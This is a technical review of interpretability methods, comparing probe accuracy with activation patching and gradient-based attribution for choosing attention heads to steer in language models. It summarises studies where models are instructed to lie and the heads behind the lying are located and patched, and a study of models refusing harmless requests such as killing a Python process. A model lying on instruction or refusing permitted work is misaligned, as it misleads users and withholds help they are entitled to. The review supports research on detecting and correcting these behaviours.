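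Patching reliably finds D only when the prompts are well matched. If $s$ varies at random between the two prompts, half of the patches move the logit by 4 and the other half don't change it.

However, leaving out D does not weaken ITI. The difference of means at D is zero, so there is no direction to steer along. Adding a constant $c$ to $d$ would change the logit by $2cs$, which helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half. Head D is a counterexample to using accuracy to measure causal importance, but not to using it to predict where a fixed vector will work, whereas head A is a counterexample to both.

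### Why a trained model might carry unused information

A network may keep information that doesn't contribute to its output, even though training rewards it for good output. One reason is that layers add to the residual stream without clearing it. Whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later one cancels it, and a head that copies from the stream can also copy what the early layer wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this material as leftover information from earlier processing.

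In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode information that their task doesn't require. They trained networks with pre-transformer architectures to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In a second version of the same size, tense varied. For one type of network, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on the first version and 82.9% after training on the second. Guessing would give 50%.

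Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a comparison on the full dataset, starting from random vectors instead lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Large language models, by contrast, learn their word vectors together with the rest of their weights. But they learn from very varied text, so information that matters for one kind of prompt may be present but unused on another.

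Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encode random information that is irrelevant to their task. In an artificial task that depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller internal vectors. This suggests that networks are more likely to store irrelevant information when they have spare capacity. Each attention head in LLaMA-7B outputs 128 numbers, far more than it needs to represent one true-or-false distinction.

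A probe may also succeed by reading a feature that merely correlates with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, if the false answers in a dataset tended to be longer than the true ones, a probe for truthfulness would score well on a head that tracked length. Editing that head might change the length of the model's answers without affecting whether they are true.

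A third cause is the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured its effect with probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

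| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have learned almost any labelling. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

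This is a reason for caution about the more powerful classifiers that some researchers now use to rank heads, since part of their accuracy may come from the classifier rather than the head. It is hard to say how much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context but has only one random label in a control task. The best strategy for the task is therefore pure memorisation. It is also less clear how to build a control task for a property of whole sentences, such as truth. Selectivity does not measure whether the model uses the information, so a probe on a head could be perfectly selective even if the model did not use that head.

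### Removing what a probe finds

If a model uses some information, deleting it should harm the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a linear probe for a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and removed the direction $w$ that the probe relied on from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{\langle h, w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

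They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. (With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.) They applied this to BERT's final layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

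Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. This figure is so high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
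| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes read the starts and ends of phrases more accurately than grammatical relations. Yet removing the phrase boundaries did not reduce word prediction accuracy, while removing grammatical relations nearly destroyed it. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085. With so few properties, it would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase boundary result is more useful, because one clear case is enough to show that information can be readable without the model using it.

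Removing information about phrase boundaries did, however, reduce accuracy when the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in most of BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when they removed phrase starts and to 56.2% when they removed phrase ends. Both losses were slightly larger than those from random removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In that case, the information would be useful to the model even though it is unused at the final layer.

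Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer later repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). In two of the three cases, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the original removal method could not show that the property itself mattered. They also removed just one direction per class, based on differences between class means. Word prediction accuracy then fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations and 65.4% for the 45 parts of speech, while random removal of equal size left it near 94%. The model did use these properties, but its performance depended on them far less than the first results implied.

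Removing phrase boundaries may have done no harm because the removal was incomplete. In *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested several interventions on BERT's encoding of whether a subject is singular or plural. They used separate probes to score how completely each intervention made its intended change, from 0 to 1. The method that Elazar and colleagues used scored 0.33 at the setting that best balanced completeness against side effects. A method that pushes activations towards the opposite value instead of erasing the information scored 1.00. A model may therefore still be able to use some of the information after an erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, so the best-known example of unused information still depends on Elazar and colleagues' method.

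### From a warning about probes to a causal vocabulary

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of this literature, Belinkov (2021) traces the problem to a disconnect between the probe and the model. Researchers train the model once, extract its activations and then train the probe on them. The model's own task plays no part in training the probe. Belinkov recommends an intervention to test whether the model relies on the information.

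Joshi and colleagues make the same point in terms of causal inference. They use "estimand" to mean the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question. A probe's estimand is decodability, which is different from the effect of changing a head.

Their example is a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the refusal by separate routes. Both explanations fit the probe's accuracy, and only an intervention can distinguish between them.

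Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For instance, papers often described probing results with causal verbs. The team classified the claims by their wording and attributed the pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary, so the figure does not mean that half of the findings are wrong.

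### Accuracy as a clue

A defender of probe accuracy can accept all of this, because a heuristic like ITI's only has to pick heads that affect truthfulness more often than random selection would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a model's 1,000 heads affect its truthfulness. A random choice of 50 heads would include about 5 of them. If the 50 heads with the highest probe accuracy included 20, the ranking would do four times as well as chance, even though the other 30, like head A, had no effect on truthfulness.

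There are reasons to expect some association between probe accuracy and causal importance. Both formulas above contain $\Delta$, so a head whose average output is the same for true and false examples scores at chance and, to a first approximation, has no average effect. Belinkov also describes studies in which probes found information that models use. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, which improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a model's predictions were more consistent with a property when that property was easier to extract. Barez and colleagues accept probing for generating hypotheses and for triage before a causal test, but not as evidence of causal relevance.

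Only experiments can show whether probe accuracy predicts causal importance well enough to be useful, and the answer may differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports fairly high accuracy and causal influence in two Llama models, but often low influence despite reasonable accuracy in Qwen3 14B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports little overlap between the features that a truth probe weights most and those that most affect the output. ITI ranks heads by probe accuracy, so a correlation across all heads would not be enough if it came only from heads with near-chance accuracy. That would justify excluding those heads, but not ranking the rest. Patching does not rely on such a correlation because it measures the causal effect directly.

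## The case for choosing heads by patching

Patching and steering both change a head's output while the model runs, so a patching score comes closer than probe accuracy to measuring what an edit will do. The main drawback of patching is the compute it requires, which grows with the number of heads.

### Average indirect effect

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. Their prompts list several example pairs, such as words with their opposites, and end with a new word. The model has to infer the task from the examples to complete the prompt correctly.

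The researchers first ran many prompts for a task $t$ and stored each head's average output at the last token, $\bar a_l^h(t)$. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated anything, and ran the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. Finally, they ran $\tilde p$ again with one head's output replaced by its stored average. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$, and the average indirect effect (AIE) is its mean over prompts and tasks:

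$$\text{CIE}(l,h \mid \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_l^h := \bar a_l^h(t)\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

$$\text{AIE}(l,h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\text{CIE}(l,h \mid \tilde p_{t,i})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_t$ is the number of shuffled prompts for task $t$, and $\tilde p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th of those prompts. If restoring one head raised the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.08 on some prompt, that head's CIE on the prompt would be 0.03.

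Todd and colleagues kept the heads with the highest AIE: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They added up these heads' average contributions to the residual stream to get a function vector for each task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal A} W_O^{l,h}\, \bar a_l^h(t)$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of chosen heads. They then gave the model only the new word, with no examples, and added $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. (The tests used only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw ten examples.) Adding the average residual stream of a whole layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%.

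The comparison with whole layers does not isolate the effect of choosing heads, because a function vector also combines outputs from several layers. But the heads that mattered on the search prompts did produce vectors that worked on quite different text. When GPT-J was prompted for a word's meaning, adding the vector for opposites made it produce the opposite 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%.

Later work has reused the method and shown that an AIE ranking is specific to the model and to the way the prompts present the task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses AIE to rank the heads of a model that processes images, separately for each relation. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that function vectors from written instructions and from examples mostly involve different heads. *Which Attention Heads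 Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Their relative importance changed considerably with model size.

### Lowering the cost with gradients

Computing the AIE requires running each shuffled prompt once without a patch and once for each head, with that head patched. This takes 449 forward passes per prompt in GPT-J and 5,121 in Llama 2 70B. An illustrative 100 shuffled prompts for each of six tasks would require about 270,000 passes in GPT-J and 3.1 million in Llama 2 70B. Probing would need one pass per example, however many heads the model has.

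Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let $a$ be a head's output on one prompt and $a'$ its output on a contrasting prompt. The estimate multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the output measure $F$:

$$\hat I = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass computes this gradient for every head. The estimate, averaged over prompt pairs, is the approximate patching effect $g^{\top}W_O\Delta$ from the previous section, because $\partial F/\partial a = W_O^{\top} g$.

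Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the estimates require two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. For the 600 prompts in the illustration, that is 1,200 forward and 600 backward passes, whatever the size of the model. They recommend ranking the components by estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones. Checking 50 heads on all 600 prompts would add 30,000 passes, about 1% of the number needed for the exhaustive search in Llama 2 70B.

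Real patching removes false positives from the top of the list, but it can't recover an important component that the estimate ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such misses. One affects patches to queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to the query barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if a very different query would redirect the attention. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

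The other cause, cancellation, can affect head outputs too. Suppose a head raises $F$ by 1.0 through its direct path and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In their examples, the original method badly underrated two components whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects.

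Their score also averages absolute effects over prompt pairs, whereas the AIE keeps the sign. A head that raises $F$ on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest would rank high on their score but have an AIE near zero. The signed average is probably the better guide for choosing where to add a constant steering vector, because adding one at such a head would help on some prompts and hurt on others.

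*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that gradient estimates are linear, so they miss the curvature of the model's response to a full-sized patch. In its experiments on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. If the error is usually this concentrated, patching a few components exactly could correct most of it.

### Probing and patching a model told to lie

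Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used both probes and patching on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They asked the model whether simple statements were true or false, under system prompts that told it either to be honest or to lie. The statements covered six topics, and the researchers kept only those that a smaller Llama model answered correctly with high confidence. They started the model's reply with words such as "The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be the answer.

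The model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts and less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts, far below the 50% expected from guessing. To be wrong so consistently, the model must have information about which statements are true.

Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output at the last token under one system prompt, then tested it under the other. In the early and middle layers, some probes were still about 90% accurate under the other prompt. After about layer 23, many fell to as low as 10%. A probe that is right only 10% of the time still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. In these later layers, the weights of probes trained separately under the two prompts also pointed in nearly opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether a statement is true and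 then, when told to lie, negates the result around layers 19–23.

Ordinary probe accuracy, measured under a single prompt, would not show this reversal, because the classes are just as easy to separate after they swap places. Comparing prompts did show it, so probes can help locate a computation when the experiment compares suitable conditions.

The patching experiments pointed to the same layers. Campbell and colleagues copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19–23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Direct logit attribution would have missed these layers because attention before layer 40 contributed little or nothing directly to the logits. Most of the direct contribution came from layers 45–75. The heads in layers 19–23 must therefore affect the answer mainly through later layers.

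These five layers contain 320 heads. To find out which of them mattered, Campbell and colleagues left out one head at a time, patched the rest, and measured accuracy on 50 statements about scientific facts. For most heads, the omission made no difference. Omitting any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy, while omitting some others raised it. On the full set of scientific facts, patching only the 46 heads gave 83% accuracy, compared with 64% for all 320. They suggest that some of the discarded heads counteracted the change, or that patching so many heads added noise.

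The search is coarse, because one statement out of 50 is worth two percentage points. A head that tipped a single borderline answer could enter the set, while one that shifted the logits without changing any answer would not. The full set of scientific facts also included the 50 statements used in the search. Other topics give a stricter test, and there the same 46 heads were less effective:

| Topic | Honest prompt (% correct) | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched | Share of the gap closed |
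|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 62% |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 33% |

Results also varied with the wording of the prompts. When the system prompt asked for answers "in a lying manner" and the reply began with a different phrase, the patch raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2.5% to 98.1%. When the system prompt asked for an "inaccurate manner" and the reply began with the original phrase, the patched model reached only 44.0%.

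The direction of the patch mattered too. With a prompt asking for deceptive answers about companies, patching honest outputs into the lying run at the 46 heads raised accuracy from 2.3% to 97.7%. Patching lying outputs into the honest run lowered accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%. In this setting, the honest outputs were enough to restore honest answers, though the honest run hardly depended on them.

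Campbell and colleagues mapped how well the probes on all 5,120 heads performed and transferred between the two prompts. They did not mark the 46 heads on these maps or compare their probe accuracy with that of the other 274 heads in the same layers. The study therefore shows that probes and patching agree on a range of layers, but not whether choosing heads by probe accuracy would have produced the same set.

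The two measurements also covered different token positions. The probes read only the last token, but patching the 46 heads at that position raised accuracy on scientific facts only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching them at the last ten positions raised it to 35.2%, and at the last 25 to 83.0%. A fair comparison of the two rankings would also have to probe the heads at the earlier positions.

### A comparison with random heads

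Campbell and colleagues did not report a comparison with 46 random heads. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, ran this kind of control on a newer and smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 20 system prompts to instruct the model to lie, with up to 100 examples for each. They replaced a head's activation in the honest run with its average from the lying runs and measured how much the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" changed, relative to the gap's original size.

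Most heads had little or no effect on their own, and those with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13–15. Yang and colleagues then patched the top $k$ heads together, for $k$ up to 30. Patching a handful of the top heads produced most of the behavioural effect, whereas patching the same number of random heads produced almost none. This is good evidence that the ranking is informative about the heads' joint effect.

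The control doesn't show how much of that information is about individual heads. Layers 13–15 contain 96 of the model's 1,024 heads, so a random set of 30 from the whole model would include about three of them. A random set drawn only from those layers would test whether the ranking distinguishes good heads from their neighbours.

Yang and colleagues also found the reversal that Campbell and colleagues had seen. The directions separating true from false statements in the honest and lying runs were similar in early layers but nearly opposite in later ones. Patching the top heads into the honest run changed the answer and produced much of this reversal. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the reversal and the lying seem to have a common cause, not that the reversal causes the lying.

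### Path patching before steering

These experiments insert stored activations, whereas representation engineering usually applies a general edit to new prompts. Sparse Activation Control, a method presented at NeurIPS in 2024, chooses heads for such an edit by path patching, which measures a head's causal effect along selected routes through the network. Xiao, Wan and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control* that the method it replaces, choosing heads by classification accuracy, can pick up biases in the data.

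The method needs pairs of prompts that differ slightly but lead to opposite responses. For example, a model may refuse to explain "How to kill a python process" but answer when "kill" becomes "stop". Xiao and colleagues stored every head's output on both prompts, then ran the original again with one head set to its value from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original values. Each head's score is the relative change in the logit of the original response's next token, averaged over $n$ pairs:

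$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{logit}_i^{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_i^{\text{original}}}{\text{logit}_i^{\text{original}}}$$

They used ten prompts of each kind, so Llama2-13b-Chat, with its 1,600 heads, needs about 16,000 patched passes per behaviour.

Holding the other heads fixed limits a patch's effect to paths through the residual stream and the MLPs. This prevents other heads from compensating for the change, but it also gives too low a score to any head that works by passing information to a later head. Some of the lying heads in layers 19–23 may work this way.

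Xiao and colleagues then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each selected head's outputs for the unwanted behaviour, with mean $\mu_-$ and covariance $\Sigma_-$, and another for the desired behaviour, with $\mu_+$ and $\Sigma_+$. During generation, they map outputs from one distribution to the other:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \Sigma_+^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}\,(a - \mu_-) + \mu_+$$

Unlike ITI's constant vector, this edit changes with the head's current output.

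The researchers tested three behaviours: correcting a false premise in a question, declining to state a personal preference, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. They compared the heads chosen by path patching with the most accurate heads under a classifier and with a random set:

| Heads steered in Llama2-13b-Chat | Corrects false premise (%) | Declines to state preference (%) | Answers harmless question (%) |
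|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.56 | 10.83 | 67 |
| Highest classification accuracy | 82.29 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Random | 84.68 | 10 | 69 |
| Path patching | 85.17 | 62.5 | 96 |

On preferences and harmless questions, the advantage of path patching is far too large to be due to chance. Steering the most accurate heads changed the model's behaviour barely more than steering random ones. On false premises, however, random heads did almost as well as path-patched ones. The scores on that test's 209 questions correspond to 178 correct answers for path patching, 177 for random heads and 172 for the most accurate heads. Xiao and colleagues describe random heads as having almost no effect, which does not fit the false-premise results.

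The way the tasks were scored may explain part of the difference between them. Path patching selected heads by their effect on the first token of a reply, such as the start of a refusal. The preference and harmless-question tests count replies with refusal phrases, so the search measured something very close to the final score on those tests. Correcting a false premise takes a longer answer, which GPT-4 judged as a whole, so the heads that affect the first token may matter less for that task.

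Xiao and colleagues also tried to steer all three behaviours at once. Their method scored 86.12%, 53.75% and 88.5%, somewhat below its scores for each behaviour separately. Editing whole layers along the average of the three concept directions gave 72.59%, 5% and 61%, worse than no steering at all. Any two behaviours shared at most 7 of about 50 causal heads, while the sets chosen by classification accuracy overlapped by more than 30% between false premises and the other tasks. The low overlap probably helped keep the edits from interfering with each other, although the two steering methods also used different transformations. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 52.45% to 50.80%.

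The method also worked on a later family of models. Without steering, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct always stated a preference when asked. With steering for this behaviour alone, the 7B model declined 50.83% of the time and the 72B model declined 85.83% of the time.

### Searching for sets of heads

Ranking heads one at a time can fail when several heads do the same job. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* while studying how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks an item from a list. One prompt gives a list and asks, for instance, which item is a fruit. They took a head's query from this prompt and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If the query carries the instruction to find a fruit, the model should now choose the fruit in the new list.

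Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, because other heads worked against it. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask $m_l^h$ over all the heads together, with values of 0 or 1:

$$q_l^h \;\leftarrow\; m_l^h\, q_{\text{source}} + (1 - m_l^h)\, q_{\text{destination}}$$

Training on 1,024 examples rewarded a higher logit for the target item and penalised large sets of heads. It selected 79 heads, about 1.5% of the total. Patching all of their queries made the model rank the target item above the others in the list in 86.3% of tests. Ablating the 79 heads cut accuracy to 22.5% on questions that the model had answered correctly, compared with 99.6% after ablating random heads.

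The same number of function-vector heads changed the choice in only 0.2% of tests, even though those heads also came from a causal search. A head's causal importance for one task may therefore be a poor guide to its importance for another. The filter heads had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model then marks matching items as it reads them, so it relies less on searching the list at the end.

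Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search for sets of heads without using prompt pairs. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_l^h$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection, where Huang's corrected experiment also intervened. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_l^h)$$

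The first term rewards predicting the correct text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate value and is clipped at the extremes. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative one towards 0. Without this term, a gate might stay open either because the head is needed for the task or because closing it would make no difference.

Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with each sign of $\lambda$, so that one fit pushes the gates open and the other pushes them closed. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open in both fits, interfering if its gate stays closed in both, and irrelevant if its gate moves whichever way it is pushed. Fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and the target can be a long chain of reasoning, for which matched prompt pairs would be difficult to write.

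The researchers checked these labels by ablation in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads made almost no difference. They also repeated the AIE search in one model, where heads with an AIE more than three standard deviations above the mean had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, so the two causal methods partly agree. This comparison used each head's highest score from ten fits because the scores varied between runs.

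Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds. On syntax questions, 68% to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in every run. Results were more stable on mathematics questions, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each support a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A head missing from one fitted set may therefore still support the task as part of another.

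## Experiments that measure decodability and causal effect together

Several groups have measured decodability and causal effect in the same network to test whether information that a probe can read usually affects the model's output. If it did, ranking heads by probe accuracy would give much the same result as ranking them by patching. Most of these studies compared layers, token positions or directions in the residual stream, so their results apply to heads only indirectly.

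### Accurate probes where an intervention does little

Nested brackets, such as ([{}]), make a convenient test because researchers can compute their structure exactly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the stack top, which is the most recent bracket still open. The researchers also probed for depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, and distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The models correctly predicted at least 98.2% of closing brackets that were ten or more positions from their opening brackets.

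Linear probes read depth and distance from the residual stream after the last layer. Sharma and colleagues then deleted directions aligned with the distance probe, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions:

| Directions deleted (of 64) | Change in accuracy, distance directions (points) | Change in accuracy, random directions (points) |
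|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

Deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy in harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels of nesting. In those versions, blocking the second layer's attention to the stack top lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

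Depth is a better example than distance of information that a probe can decode but the model does not need, since the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in the harder versions. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average.

The comparison with the attention link also changes two things at once, because the researchers deleted directions in one case and cut a link in the other. A probe on the residual stream identified the bracket at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. Deleting that probe's direction did much less damage than cutting the link, even though the model clearly needs this information.

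The location of the deletion also matters. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe-aligned directions from the second layer's queries and keys instead, the share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from its usual 0.98 or so. They report no random control for this test, but the result suggests that the second layer uses the information to decide where to attend, and that the copy in the final residual stream is left over.

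An intervention can also fail because the same information is available elsewhere. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five examples of one of eight tasks, such as capitalising a word or repeating it. Their probes assigned each activation to the task with the nearest average activation. At the last token of the examples, the probes identified the task with 100% accuracy in layers 4, 12 and 20, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

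The researchers then replaced the residual stream at this token with its average on prompts for another task. They tried this at each of the 28 layers, and it never made the model perform the other task. Setting the activation to zero in layer 14 did not reduce accuracy.

Replacing many positions at once gave a very different result. In the following test, 50 prompts asked the model to repeat a word, and the researchers inserted activations from capitalisation prompts at layer 8:

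| Tokens replaced | Model capitalises instead (%) |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the examples | 96 |
| Only the answers in the examples | 94 |
| Only the inputs in the examples | 0 |

In a separate test, replacing one to three answer positions never switched the task, replacing ten switched it 10% of the time, and replacing all of them switched it 90% of the time. Activations from a random source and noise of matching size had no effect. Success was limited to certain tasks. The success rate averaged 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%.

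As the probes indicated, the examples therefore contain information the model uses. Each example is dispensable because the others carry the same information. But probe accuracy poorly predicted where an edit would work. The edit succeeded at layer 8 and almost never by layer 16, while accuracy was perfect in layers both before and after this drop.

Cheng and Zhang conclude that probe accuracy "completely fails to predict causal importance". Their data don't support a claim that strong, because probe accuracy was 100% everywhere and so couldn't distinguish more important locations from less important ones. Their single-position replacements also left out the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Todd and colleagues built function vectors from head outputs at that token, and those vectors could switch a model's task.

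### Effects where probes do worse

The same experiments on Llama-3.2-3B also showed the reverse mismatch, with lower probe accuracy at a position where noise had a large effect. At the first token of the new word the model had to process, probes identified the task only 62.5% to 83.3% of the time. Yet adding noise there in layers 0 to 14 reduced the model's accuracy by 53% to 100%, while noise at the last example token had no effect. Ranking these two positions by probe accuracy would therefore get their order of causal importance wrong. However, noise at the new word also damages information about the word itself, so the drop in accuracy may not come from a loss of information about the task.

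Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causal effect in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and determines the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They trained linear probes to read the count from different tokens, and patched token activations between 20 pairs of images with different counts.

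| Token | Layers | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Patching changes the model's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Yes |

The most surprising result is for object tokens in the middle layers. Huang and Chang took a shape that appeared in both a two-object image and a one-object image, and moved its token from the first image to the second. The shape was the same in both, but the model's count rose from one to two, so the token must have held some information about the whole image.

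When the source image contained three objects, the patch raised the count from one to two but never to three. The information was imprecise, as the low probe accuracy also indicated, so the probe and patching results conflict less than they seem to.

The order of the computation plausibly explains both cases of high probe accuracy without a causal effect. By the final layers, little or no attention remains to carry information from the object tokens to CLS. In the middle layers, CLS already contains a good estimate of the count, but later layers keep adding information from the objects and can override a patched value. Huang and Chang offer a similar explanation, which they call preliminary.

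The choice of label also affects the comparison. In the early layers, probes for the total count had low accuracy, but patching an object's token into an empty part of the grid still raised the model's count. An early token probably records only that an object is present at that spot, information that a later layer needs for counting. A probe for the presence of an object might have detected this easily. Similarly, a head with low probe accuracy on one label may carry other information that the behaviour depends on.

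### Which parts of a truth probe's direction matter

A probe's direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. A probe on the residual stream at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

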